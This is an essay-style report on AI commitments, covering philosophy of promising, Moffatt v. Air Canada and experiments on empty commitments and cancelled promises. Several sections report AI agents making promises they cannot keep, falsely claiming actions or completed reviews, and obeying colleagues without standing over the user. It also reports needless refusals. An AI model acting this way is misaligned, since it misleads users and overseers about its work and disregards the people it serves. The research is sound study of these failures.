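His most interesting point is that if only agents can be trusted, then only agents can be distrusted, and people lose a way of criticizing machines. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) imagine a health insurer that uses an AI system to predict customers' illnesses and raise their premiums. A customer could reasonably distrust the system even if independent agencies had certified it, because the insurer would profit from overestimating the risks. In this case, though, it seems at least as accurate to say that the customer distrusts the insurer.

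Viehoff also describes a compromise by Philip Nickel, who thinks that people trust a medical AI system when they give it discretion over something valuable and expect it to serve its proper purpose. If it fails, they blame its designer. This fits Felix's situation fairly well, since he can say that the assistant ought to have sent the report and can complain to the company.

None of this settles whether the assistant made a commitment. Even if people agreed that it is correct to speak of trusting a ladder, the ladder wouldn't have promised anything.

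### Three different claims

When people say that an AI system can make commitments, they may mean any of these:

- **The system is morally bound.** The assistant itself owes Felix the report.
- **The system behaves as if it were bound.** Having written "by Friday" changes what the assistant does. It tries harder to send the report, warns Felix if there is a problem, and stops if he says he doesn't need it.
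- **People are entitled to treat the system as bound.** Felix may plan around the message, ask for an explanation if nothing arrives, and complain.

Each can be true without the others. The dishonest borrower is morally bound but doesn't act like it. A simple calendar program could turn every "by Friday" into a task, follow up on it and delete it on request, and nobody would think the program owed them anything. Even if the assistant can't owe Felix a report, he might be entitled to hold somebody to Monday's message, because a company that lets its software send such messages may have to honor them.

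This kind of entitlement has become more important as people use AI systems to write their email. Cousens asks in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games* whether someone who gets an emailed promise or job offer has really been promised or offered anything, now that a language model may have written it. If such messages bound nobody, people would have good reason to stop acting on them, even those a person wrote.

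Much of the disagreement between the sceptics and their opponents comes from mixing these claims. Ryan and Hatherley argue that AI systems can't be morally bound, but their arguments give no reason to think that a system won't behave as if it were. Fleig-Goldstein's tests are good evidence about behaviour, but a sceptic can accept every result and still deny that the system owes anybody anything. Leighton (2025), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, similarly thinks that the wider debate conflates separate dimensions of meaning and agency.

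An evaluation of commitment-keeping has to measure behaviour. It can treat "meeting commitments because one has them" as a causal claim and test whether the promise changes what the system does. It doesn't need to establish that the system is morally bound, and a good result wouldn't show that it is.

But an evaluator can't tell from behaviour alone what to count. Somebody has to decide which sentences are promises, who they are made to, who may cancel them, and what excuses are acceptable. Those decisions depend on what users are entitled to expect. For example, the rules of the test could count "you will have it by Friday" as a promise because a reasonable customer would plan around it. The evaluator could then judge whether the system kept the promise without deciding whether it had really committed to anything, just as a referee can judge whether a chess program's move is legal without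 deciding whether the program agreed to play.

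## Who is bound when an AI system makes a promise

Suppose Marta finds a charge she doesn't recognize on her internet bill. She asks about it in the chat window on her provider's website, and an AI assistant replies, "I'll look into this and follow up next week." The provider built the assistant around a language model that it rents from an AI developer. Marta closes the window and waits, but nobody contacts her.

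Whether or not an AI system can meet the conditions for promising, somebody may owe Marta a follow-up. The "I" in the message could refer to the conversation she had, the model that generated the words, the product the provider built around the model, or the provider itself.

### The conversation and the model

The conversation is the narrowest candidate for what the promise binds. After Marta closes the window, only a stored transcript remains, if the provider keeps one. If she comes back, a program can feed the transcript to a model again, and the model may well apologize, but Marta will have been the one who followed up.

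The model lasts longer. It is a very large file of numbers, and the developer can run many copies at once. But talking to Marta doesn't change the file, so it has no record of her or her bill. If the model owed every follow-up that any of its copies announced, it would owe them to the customers of many companies, with no information about who they were and no way to reach them unless those companies supplied one.

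Developers also replace models often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 and that existing conversations automatically continued on newer models. If GPT-5.1 told a user on 9 March "I'll follow up next week", a newer model would have replaced it in that conversation before the follow-up was due. The model can also change within a conversation on the same day, because ChatGPT switches paying users of GPT-5.4 Thinking to a smaller model when they reach their usage limit.

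A model can also remain in use after losing the chance to keep a promise. OpenAI announced that it would remove o3 from ChatGPT in August 2026, but it kept the model available to outside developers. After the removal, o3 would no longer be answering the ChatGPT users it had talked to.

When a human employee leaves, her successor takes over her files and keeps the firm's commitments to its customers, even though the successor hasn't personally promised them anything. A replacement model is in much the same position, which is a good reason to think the promise to Marta did not belong to the old model either.

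### The product and the company

The product is the model plus its instructions, stored notes, tools and perhaps a scheduler. If it saved a note about Marta's bill and set a timer, the note could prompt whichever model the provider is using next week. The product is therefore the smallest of these units that could keep the promise without Marta's help. It can send her an apology, but it can refund her only if the provider has authorized it to spend the provider's money.

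If the provider scrapped the assistant on Thursday, Marta would still think someone owed her an answer, and she would probably be satisfied if an employee phoned her instead. This suggests that the provider owes the follow-up and that the product is just the usual way it delivers one. The provider has a legal identity, staff and a bank account, all of which survive a change of model. The difficulty with treating the provider as bound is that it may have no employee who knows about the promise, whereas a human clerk who promises to call back knows about it.

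The developer is further removed, since it said nothing to Marta in its own name. It may have no part in the conversation if it publishes a model for others to run on their own machines, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models in 2025. If Marta ran such an assistant on her own computer, she would be its operator, and "I'll follow up next week" would be more like a reminder she had set for herself.

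An AI system's promise sometimes binds its user. If Felix's assistant emails a supplier to say "we will pay by Friday", the supplier will expect the money from Felix or his employer. Agents now also shop for their users. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) explain how to give an agent a payment card and warn that approving a purchase does not confirm the order, so users should check for the merchant's confirmation. If an agent reported "I've ordered it" as soon as its user approved the purchase, the user could wrongly believe that the merchant had agreed to the sale.

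### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, had to decide who was responsible for what a chatbot said. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that said the airline would not consider claims after travel.

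Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

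He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. (The damages seem to be ten dollars short. The two fares in the ruling add up to 1,640.36 dollars, but Rivers worked from a total of 1,630.36.)

Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, not for breaking a promise. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that this had caused a loss. The chatbot had misdescribed an existing refund procedure and had not said that it would do anything itself.

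Marta's case would fit this ground less well. "I'll follow up next week" is about the future, and it may not have been false when she read it. She might argue that it implied the provider had some process for following up, when it had none. She would also need to show a loss, and the missed follow-up may have led only to a week's delay and an irritating phone call. Even if a tribunal awarded her nothing, she could still reasonably complain that the provider hadn't done what it said it would.

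The ruling has limited authority because it is not a court decision, as the legal magazine Business Law Today points out. Air Canada also never produced the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so a company that produces its terms might do better. Barry Sookman's legal commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the ruling as a small step from earlier cases about companies' liability for pre-programmed tools.

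Legislators have also left little room for the airline's argument. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, two companies' software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Neither law settles whether a particular chatbot message was a promise or only an estimate.

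### Whether a company can be trusted to keep its word

If the provider owes Marta the follow-up, then trusting the assistant's message might mean trusting the provider. But Katherine Hawley, whose commitment account makes promises important to trust, doubted that trust was the right attitude to take towards companies. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, she concluded that we would lose very little if we judged groups only on their reliability.

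Hawley thought that individuals, like the colleague with too much lunch, have no general duty to be reliable, so we need the idea of trustworthiness to pick out the particular matters in which a person does owe us reliability. Public institutions are different, she argued, because we can simply require them to be reliable in whatever matters to us.

She also thought that anger at a group could usually be redirected at individual people. You can resent whoever painted graffiti on your front door without knowing who it was, but you wouldn't resent the wind for blowing litter into your garden. Marta could resent whoever at the provider let the assistant announce follow-ups without giving it any way to make them.

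Hawley's account of group statements fits chatbots well. She argued that a spokesperson is responsible for doing her job properly but not for the truth of what she says on the group's behalf, and that the group need not answer for its truth either. The group's statement can be "like a reading provided by a complex machine". The machine's designers, operators and maintainers are responsible for the reading's accuracy, although none of them is asserting it. Hawley used the machine only as a comparison, but a machine did produce the statement in Marta's case.

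Hawley's argument is weaker for private companies that make promises. Marta's provider has no general duty to contact customers about charges they don't recognize, so any duty to contact Marta comes from the message. We therefore need to identify what this company owes this customer, as Hawley said we do with individuals. Hawley did not think her arguments were conclusive, and she allowed that groups might be trustworthy.

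Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, replied to her with a different commitment account, on which trusting someone to do something means being confident that a commitment will motivate them to do it. The trusted party must be able to make commitments, act on them, and respond to reasons that other people offer. Bennett argued that many organizations can do all three. They sign contracts, work out their legal obligations, and sometimes change course when people argue with them, as a trade union may when its members object to its strategy.

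Trust in an organization can't always be explained as trust in its members. Bennett observed that people may stay confident in an institution when its staff changes, or when they know nothing about its staff. They may also think well of everyone who works there and still expect its bureaucracy to defeat them.

Bennett accepted that Hawley might be right about resentment. Many people were angry with BP after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but the company's negligence was hardly a personal slight against them. Some philosophers also think that resentment makes sense only towards something that can feel the pain it has caused. Bennett therefore stopped defining trust by resentment. This makes it easier to say that people trust companies, but weakens the link between trust and betrayal that most philosophers use to separate trust from reliance.

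His requirement about motivation matters in Marta's case. He describes a friend who promises to meet you at the pub, forgets, and turns up anyway because she made the same promise to someone else in the group. Her turning up isn't evidence that she is trustworthy. Now suppose that the provider kept no record of the assistant's message, but its billing department happened to review Marta's account the following week and wrote to her. Marta would have her answer, but the promise wouldn't have motivated the provider, just as the friend's promise to you didn't motivate her. A company can be bound by a promise it has no record of, but it can't act because of that promise.

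It therefore seems best to say that Marta relies on the product and, if she trusts anyone, trusts the provider. One can be justified without the other. A provider might almost never send follow-ups but give a generous credit to every customer who complains about a missing one. Marta could trust that provider to make amends, but she would be foolish to make plans that depend on receiving a follow-up from the assistant.

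### What OpenAI asks of its models

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Several rules in the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* apply to a message like Marta's. The assistant should not mislead people, either by deliberately saying something false or by withholding something important, and it should not tell even white lies. It should be forthright about its capabilities and actions, and express uncertainty, including about the future, when this would affect what the user does. If it makes a significant error, it should try to acknowledge the error immediately, then correct it or ask for guidance.

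Under these rules, an assistant that can't contact Marta shouldn't tell her it will follow up, even if saying so might reassure her. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026 and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

An honest assistant can still break a promise. It could have a working scheduler on Monday, truthfully tell Marta that it will follow up, and lose its note about the follow-up on Tuesday. It would not have lied, and if nothing started it again, it would never have a chance to admit the error.

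The company that deploys the model also has some control over how honest it is. In the 2025 version, the rule against lying is a default that explicit instructions can override. OpenAI gives the example of a business that tells its chatbot, Fred, to hide that it runs on GPT-4. Fred is supposed to comply, although the business may be breaking OpenAI's usage policies if it misleads people. How candid an assistant is with Marta may therefore depend partly on instructions from her provider that she can't see.

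Testers need to consider context when they decide what counts as a promise. In one example from the same document, a user jokes that the assistant is their favourite AI and asks it not to tell the others, and the model answer is "Your secret's safe with me!" Testers should not score that as a commitment to confidentiality. If the user had just disclosed an illness, the same words would be a serious assurance about what happens to the data, and the company would have to honour it.

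OpenAI has also measured how consistently its models follow the specification. The rate rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover the whole specification, not promises in particular, and they exclude products that other companies build with the models.

### Testing the unit that could keep the promise

Testing a bare model can't show whether Marta's provider follows up with her. The model may answer her question with "I'll follow up next week", but nothing in the test setup can contact her. An evaluator can still use a bare model to study restraint by telling it which tools it has and checking whether it promises only what those tools allow.

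To find out whether promises are kept, the evaluator has to test the deployed product, with the provider's own instructions, storage and scheduler. The evaluator should close the conversation, wait until the promise is due or move the system's clock forward, and check what reaches the customer. Some runs should also replace the model partway through, since companies do this. If the product keeps 90% of its promises when the model stays the same but only 60% when a new one takes over, customers need to know, even if both models score well when tested alone.

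Scoring is harder when a human helps keep the promise. Suppose the assistant passes Marta's case to an employee, who phones her on Wednesday. If the promise was the provider's, the provider has kept it, and the assistant did its part by handing the case over. If the employee phoned for an unrelated reason, the assistant deserves no credit. The evaluator needs the product's logs to tell these cases apart, because Marta receives the same phone call in both.

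The results should then name the whole configuration tested, not just the model. Two internet providers could rent the same model and give it almost the same instructions, but only one might connect it to a scheduler. The provider with the scheduler would follow up with most of its customers and the other with none, so a single score under the model's name would not help Marta choose between them.

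## Promises the system has no means of keeping

Suppose Marta's provider is the one without a scheduler. Its assistant tells her "I'll follow up next week", but nothing in the system can start it again then. An evaluator can catch this failure on the day of the promise by recording exactly what the assistant promised and comparing it with what the system can do.

### Writing a promise down as a record

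Computer scientists designed records of commitments long before language models, so that programs from different companies could make agreements. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, described a commitment as a relation between a debtor, a creditor, a condition the debtor must bring about, and the group whose rules apply. The parties can create, discharge, or cancel a commitment, release the debtor from it, or transfer either party's role to someone else.

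Fornara and Colombetti (2002), in *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*, added a time period and a status to each commitment. A conditional commitment becomes active when its condition holds, and is then fulfilled or violated depending on what happens during the period. Their record leaves out the debtor's state of mind, since a program can't inspect the reasoning of another company's program.

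Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, use a version with six parts. For the message "I'll remind you at 9", it might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Debtor | The assistant |
| Creditor | The user |
| Condition | It is 9 o'clock |
| Action | Send the user the reminder |
| Deadline | A few minutes past 9 |
| Release | The user says they no longer need it |

Some of these entries require interpretation. A reminder at 9:05 is fine for paying the rent but useless for a call that starts at 9. The release entry depends on who may cancel the promise, and *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) adds anyone the operator's policy allows.

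One could also dispute who owes the reminder, since it may be Marta's provider rather than the assistant. Tang and colleagues name the assistant and consider only what its own setup allows. If an employee of the provider read every chat in the evening and followed up by hand, the provider could keep a promise that the assistant alone could not.

### Empty promises, false claims and missing tool calls

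Tang and colleagues call a promise of later action an empty commitment if nothing in the assistant's tools or runtime can carry it out. The runtime is the surrounding program that starts the model, and it determines whether the model ever runs again without a new message. A promise can be empty in three ways:

- **Capability failure:** no tool performs the action. An assistant without an email tool writes "I'll email you the summary".
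- **Temporal failure:** the action falls due when the assistant isn't running, and nothing will start it. Marta's follow-up is an example.
- **Agentive failure:** somebody else has to act, and the assistant has no way to pass the job on. It writes "A colleague will call you back", but no colleague hears about it.

The last type follows Fornara and Colombetti's earlier principle that one agent can't normally commit another directly. It can only make a request, which the other may accept.

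An assistant can also claim to have acted instead of promising to, writing "Done! Reminder set for 9" when it has set no reminder. Tang and colleagues call this a false action claim. If the assistant has a reminder tool and promises a reminder but never calls the tool, they call the promise unanchored. Unlike an empty promise, it could have been kept, but the user still gets no reminder.

"Once you send the file, I'll review it" doesn't count as a promise the system has no means of keeping, because the assistant will run again when the user sends the file. Promises inside text that the assistant drafts for the user, such as a cover letter that ends "I will follow up next week", don't count either.

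### How often models make promises they can't keep

The researchers collected 293 requests for something to happen later. Users asked for reminders, for an alert when something happened, such as a software test finishing, for a call from a staff member, for a document to arrive the next day, or for the assistant to remember something next time. The researchers put each request to four small open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters: Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3. They ran OpenAI's much more capable GPT-6.1 Sol separately.

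The researchers tested each model in five setups. The table shows how often the four small models failed when given no information about their runtime. A failure is a reply that contains an empty commitment, a false action claim or an unanchored promise.

| Setup | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools: clock, calculator, document search | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
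| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to send tickets to human staff | 23.7% |

Without tools, 37.2% of replies contained an empty commitment, and another 8.7% claimed an action that had never happened. In 41.2% of replies, the models openly declined or told users how to get the result themselves. Each added tool removed most of the failures it addressed. With a scheduler, time-related failures almost vanished, but the models still promised to send emails and remember preferences.

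Models did not always use the right tool when they had it. The small models made 7.6% of the promises that needed the scheduler without calling it, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for missing details. In 10.4% of replies with a memory tool available, the assistant told users it had saved something when it hadn't. Llama, which failed in half its replies without tools, used the tools most readily when it had them. Gemma and Qwen declined more often than Llama without tools, but they also declined more reminders that they could have set.

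The assistant's role affected which promises it made. When the researchers told the models to act as customer support for an energy company, the failure rate without tools fell to 30.6%. But promises that a colleague or team would act rose from 1.3% to 27.3% of all promises of later action. A company like Marta's provider should therefore check with particular care what its assistant promises on behalf of its staff.

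Without tools, GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies. It did not falsely claim to have taken an action in any setup, and it usually declined openly. With a scheduler, it left 1.2% of its promises unanchored.

The 45.9% figure is less alarming than it looks, for several reasons. The researchers wrote 153 of the requests themselves, partly because they found no usable ones in public chatbot logs. Across both roles, the small models failed on 51.7% of the researchers' own requests, but on only 26.2% of those adapted from voice-assistant commands and 12.0% of those from customer support. The researchers' own requests included most of those about memory, where models make promises most readily. The experiment also shows only what models do when a user asks for something to happen later. Few users asked for this in a sample of chats from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers estimated that the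 replies therefore contained only about 0.4 empty commitments per thousand.

The automatic checker also flagged too many replies. It caught 92% of the failures that human annotators identified, but only 69% of the replies it flagged were failures. It typically mistook an honest refusal or a question for an empty promise. The failure rate is still at least 31.5% after removing these false alarms, without adding the failures the checker missed.

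GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge inside the checker, so it graded its own replies. Leniency towards itself might explain part of the gap, though probably not most of a tenfold difference. It also ran with different settings from the small models.

The test also ends after one reply and uses simulated tools. The checker looks for a call to a suitable tool but doesn't compare the call's details with the promise, so a reminder set for 9 p.m. would count as backing a promise for 9 a.m. The real rate of useless promises could be higher when tools are available.

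### What the fixes cost

Tang and colleagues tried three fixes. The simplest was to describe the runtime in the model's instructions, with facts such as "You run only when the user sends a message." The second was a "capability card" with direct instructions to call the right tool immediately or say plainly that the model couldn't help. The third was to run the checker on every reply before the user saw it and have the same model rewrite the flagged replies.

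The table gives approximate results for the small models. Needless refusals are the share of requests the system could have served but declined.

| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Needless refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 15% | 7% |
| State the runtime | 25% | 15% | 9% |
| Capability card | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| Check and rewrite | 3% | 2% | 8% |

Telling the model about its runtime nearly halved failures when it had no tools, but made no difference when it had a scheduler. A model that knows it can't act between messages may still not call the tool that would act for it. The card worked much better without tools, but with a scheduler it more than doubled needless refusals.

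Rewriting looks like the best of the three, although with a memory tool it raised needless refusals by five percentage points. However, the checker that chose which replies to rewrite also scored the results, so some of the improvement may come from promises reworded in ways the checker no longer recognizes. Rewriting also never adds a missing tool call, so someone who asked for a reminder still doesn't have one, although they may now learn that the assistant hasn't set it.

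### False reports of finished work

Agents can also mislead people about work they claim to have finished. This matters for commitment-keeping because users won't ask an agent to explain a failure that it has reported as a success.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five reviewing jobs, such as auditing a billing service or deciding whether a collection of 240 mathematical proofs was ready for approval. The researchers checked that each collection was small enough for the main models to process at once, and asked the agents to describe the scope of their review. They then compared each agent's report with the log of what it had opened. The standard was generous, since they counted a file as opened if the agent had seen one distinctive line from it.

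In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It falsely claimed that its review was complete in 52.8% of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

The researchers had planted defects in the files to test whether the false claims mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the files needed another review.

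In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to share the work with other agents or forbade it. Sharing led to far fewer incomplete reviews, so the share of all runs with a misleading report fell from 46% to about 31%. But it did not make agents more candid about what they had missed, and 93.8% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, up from 80.7%.

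These rates don't describe ordinary work, because the researchers made the jobs demanding when simpler collections didn't reliably produce false reports. They also had to repeat some runs in which an agent's last message said work was still under way and no review followed, which is much like making an empty commitment.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from real use. It examined 435 reports from programmers' sessions with agents and found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. Users needed 4.3 further messages on average to deal with such a problem.

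Admissions of failure seem much more credible than claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, found nine reports that the records contradicted, and all nine claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion.

### What a success score misses, and what refusals hide

A task-success score gives zero both to an agent that fails and admits it and to one that fails and claims success. A customer who is falsely told that a refund has been issued may wait for it instead of trying again. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) separated the two kinds of failure on *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to the customer service test τ-bench. Of 1,730 failed conversations, 616 ended with the agent falsely claiming to have done the job.

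False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telephone support, where the simulated customer can use tools to check whether the phone works. Systems may make fewer false claims when users can check them, but Advani had only one set of tasks of this kind, so something else about those tasks could explain the difference.

Successful tasks can also contain faults. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found violations in 27% to 78% of three models' successes on the original τ-bench, depending on the model and the type of task. A language model judged the violations, which included breaches of policy as well as false statements to customers. The database can be correct even when the agent skipped an identity check or promised to email the customer without having an email tool.

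Counting only false promises is not enough, because an assistant that refuses every request never makes one. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, assistants with a scheduler could fully serve 193 of the 293 requests. An assistant that refused them all would have a failure rate of zero and be useless, so the researchers always report needless refusals alongside failures. The setup without tools can't reveal needless refusals, because every request there is impossible and refusing is always right. GPT-6.1 Sol's low failure rate in that setup is therefore reassuring only because it also made no needless refusals when it had a scheduler.

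A reply that only asks a question counts as neither a failure nor a refusal, so an assistant that answered every request with a question would score zero on both rates. When GPT-6.1 Sol had a scheduler, it often asked questions and backed only 34.8% of its replies with a tool call, compared with 54.8% for the small models. Asking "what time?" is sensible when a user has said only "tomorrow morning", but the test stops before the user can answer, so it doesn't show whether the assistant would then have set the reminder.

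## Remembering a promise, being released from it, and failing with an excuse

Suppose Felix's assistant has a working scheduler and everything else it needs to send the report by Friday. A tester who checks Felix's inbox on Friday evening could still misjudge whether the assistant kept its promise. The report might have arrived by luck, or it might be missing because the promise required the assistant not to send it.

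### Four Fridays

On the first Friday, the assistant has lost its note about Monday's message. A colleague happens to ask it to send the sales figures to the whole department, and Felix is on the mailing list. He gets his report on time, but not because of the promise. In a more hostile version, which Hinchman counts as a betrayal, someone does what you trusted her to do without remembering your trust, and would firmly refuse if she remembered. Felix's assistant is only forgetful, but he still has no reason to count on it next week, when the colleague may not ask.

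By the second Friday, Felix no longer needed the report. His meeting had fallen through on Wednesday, and he had told the assistant not to send it. The assistant replied that it understood, then sent the report anyway. A tester who checked the result against Monday's message would record a success, even though Felix had released the assistant from its promise. An unwanted report wastes only a few seconds of his time, but the same mistake with an order for office furniture would be much more serious.

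On the third Friday, the sales figures are corrupted, so the assistant holds the report back and tells Felix why. In Hinchman's main example, Ben has promised to harvest the crops of two friends, Albert and Andrew, while they are away. Locusts swarm Ben's farm and Albert's next door, and Ben is so busy fighting them off that he harvests neither friend's crops. He owes Andrew an apology, though he has a good excuse. He has disappointed Albert's trust but not betrayed it, and owes him only an explanation, because fighting off the locusts protected Albert's crops better than harvesting them would have.

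An assistant that withholds a misleading report is in the same position as Ben with Albert. If it had sent nothing because an outage elsewhere took up all its time, it would be in the same position as Ben with Andrew and would have a real failure to answer for.

On the fourth Friday, the mail server is down. The assistant puts the report in a shared folder that Felix will have open at the meeting, and messages him to say so. Riedener and Schwind, in *The Point of Promises*, give the example of Eve, who promises to wear her red jacket so that Joel can spot her at a rally. If she later decides she prefers her yellow coat, which is just as easy to see, she may wear that as long as she tells him in time. They argue that someone who makes a promise communicates, often without spelling it out, a reason to do the promised thing for the other person's sake. They call this reason the promise's "point".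 A substitute fulfils the promise if the point clearly favours it at least as much as the original act.

This test is strict. If Alice promises to meet Brandon at the pub because he has had a bad week, she can't send him a Led Zeppelin album instead, even if it would also cheer him up. Company and music are different kinds of good, and he could reasonably prefer either. Similarly, the assistant can use the shared folder, but it shouldn't replace Felix's table of figures with a written summary unless he agrees.

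| What happened | Did the assistant do the promised act? | Did it keep its commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| It forgot, but sent the report for another reason | Yes | No |
| It sent the report after Felix cancelled | Yes | No, because it ignored his release |
| It withheld a misleading report and told him why | No | Yes |
| It used the shared folder and told him | Not exactly | Yes |

### Who decides that a promise no longer applies

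The last two rows could give an assistant too much freedom, since it might decide that Felix doesn't need the report and drop the promise for his own good. On authority views, the obligation stands until the creditor releases the promiser, but Hinchman thinks it can lapse by itself when circumstances defeat the purpose that both parties understood. For example, someone who promised to grill at a picnic needn't do so in a thunderstorm, even if a stubborn guest insists.

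But Hinchman also counts an honest misreading as a betrayal. In another version of the picnic, the cook comes from the South and assumes that nobody grills in near-freezing weather, though her northern friends regularly do. She bears them no ill will, but she still fails them by not lighting the grill. Riedener and Schwind likewise give weight to the promisee's point of view. In their example, Rose promised to help baptize Sam's daughter for the good of the child's soul, and then lost her faith. She still owes Sam her help if he could hear all her new arguments and still reasonably believe in baptism.

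An AI assistant can usually avoid the dispute by asking Felix, which takes seconds and settles the question on either view. The disagreement matters mainly when it can't reach him before the deadline.

### An experiment on cancelled promises

Asking the creditor matters more when several people share an assistant, because someone else may try to cancel the promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* tests how models respond when this happens. It uses "standing" for the entitlement to release a particular commitment, which belongs to the creditor or to someone the creditor or the operator's policy authorizes. Standing doesn't depend on rank, so a junior colleague whom the creditor named to decide may have it even if the creditor's manager doesn't.

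The researchers scripted 1,440 episodes in a simulated workplace chat. In one, an employee asks the assistant to order twelve monitor arms once a supplier's quote comes in. The assistant's reply is an assigned promise, one the researchers wrote so that every model starts with the same commitment. Other conversations follow, and then someone cancels the request. After one or twenty more steps, the model gets an automatic notice that the quote has arrived, and the researchers check whether it places the order.

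The episodes varied in who cancelled: the creditor, a colleague the creditor had named to decide, another colleague, the creditor's manager or a bot. The speaker might cancel outright, hint at cancelling or report that the creditor had cancelled. In some episodes, a colleague claimed that the task was impossible. In others, the creditor cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead.

The experiment counts two errors separately. "Unauthorized release" is dropping a promise on the word of someone who lacks standing, without consulting the creditor. "Override" is carrying out a promise after a valid release. Neither rate is very informative alone, because an assistant could avoid unauthorized release by never dropping a promise, or avoid override by dropping every promise.

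The table shows the results for the 1,080 episodes that the researchers did not use for tuning, when the operator had stated no policy on cancellations.

| Model | Dropped when nobody had cancelled | Override | Unauthorized release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 67% | 18% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 53% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 32% | 61% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 4% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 21% | 58% |
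| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% | 28% |

Even when the creditor cancelled directly, Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise in 69% of runs. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then acted a few turns later when the notice arrived. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when an ordinary colleague cancelled directly, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. Sol's overall rate is much lower because it usually checked with the creditor when a colleague only hinted or when the message came from a bot.

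The two errors seem to have different causes. To avoid override, a model has to remember the cancellation until the notice arrives, and the smaller models often forget it before then. Larger models remember it better, but that doesn't help them judge whose cancellations count. They tend to treat a direct request from whoever is speaking as decisive, so a better memory can make them obey the wrong person more consistently.

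Letting the smaller models reason before they answered had a similar effect. Gemma's override rate fell from 53% to 9%, while its unauthorized releases, after subtracting the promises it would have dropped anyway, rose from 11% to 46%.

Size is a plausible but unproven explanation. The two Qwen models also differ in version and numerical precision, Llama mostly forgets, and GPT-6 Luna makes both errors. Five of the six models made a related mistake when the creditor cancelled and a colleague said to go ahead after all. They acted on the colleague's word in 67% to 100% of runs, often without waiting for the notice. The sixth, Sol, did so in 8%.

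### What reduces each error

The researchers next gave the models information that a real assistant would have to work out for itself. They call these interventions oracles. In the first, they told the models that only the person who received a promise, or someone that person names, can release the assistant from it. Unauthorized releases fell from 64% to 37% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 28% to 7% for Sol, but the smaller models' override rates barely changed.

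The second oracle was a note, shown at every step, that listed the open commitment and its creditor. This cut unauthorized releases further, to 10% for Qwen3.8-27B and zero for Sol. But it raised override from 53% to 74% for Gemma and from 21% to 37% for Luna, because the note still listed the commitment as open after the creditor had cancelled it, and the models treated it as open. When the researchers added a line recording any valid release, override fell to 32% for Gemma and 3% for Luna, but Llama did not improve.

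Real assistants have no oracle, so the researchers also gave five of the models a ledger in which they could record each promise, its creditor and any change in its status. They left out Sol, which had no override to correct. With the ledger alone, override almost disappeared in every model except Llama. However, in 42% to 85% of runs, the models recorded cancellations by people without standing as valid. Gemma's net rate of unauthorized release rose from 11% to 55%.

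A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a promise corrected much of this. The table shows how often the models did everything right, which in some episodes included telling the creditor what had happened.

| Model | Neither | Policy only | Ledger only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
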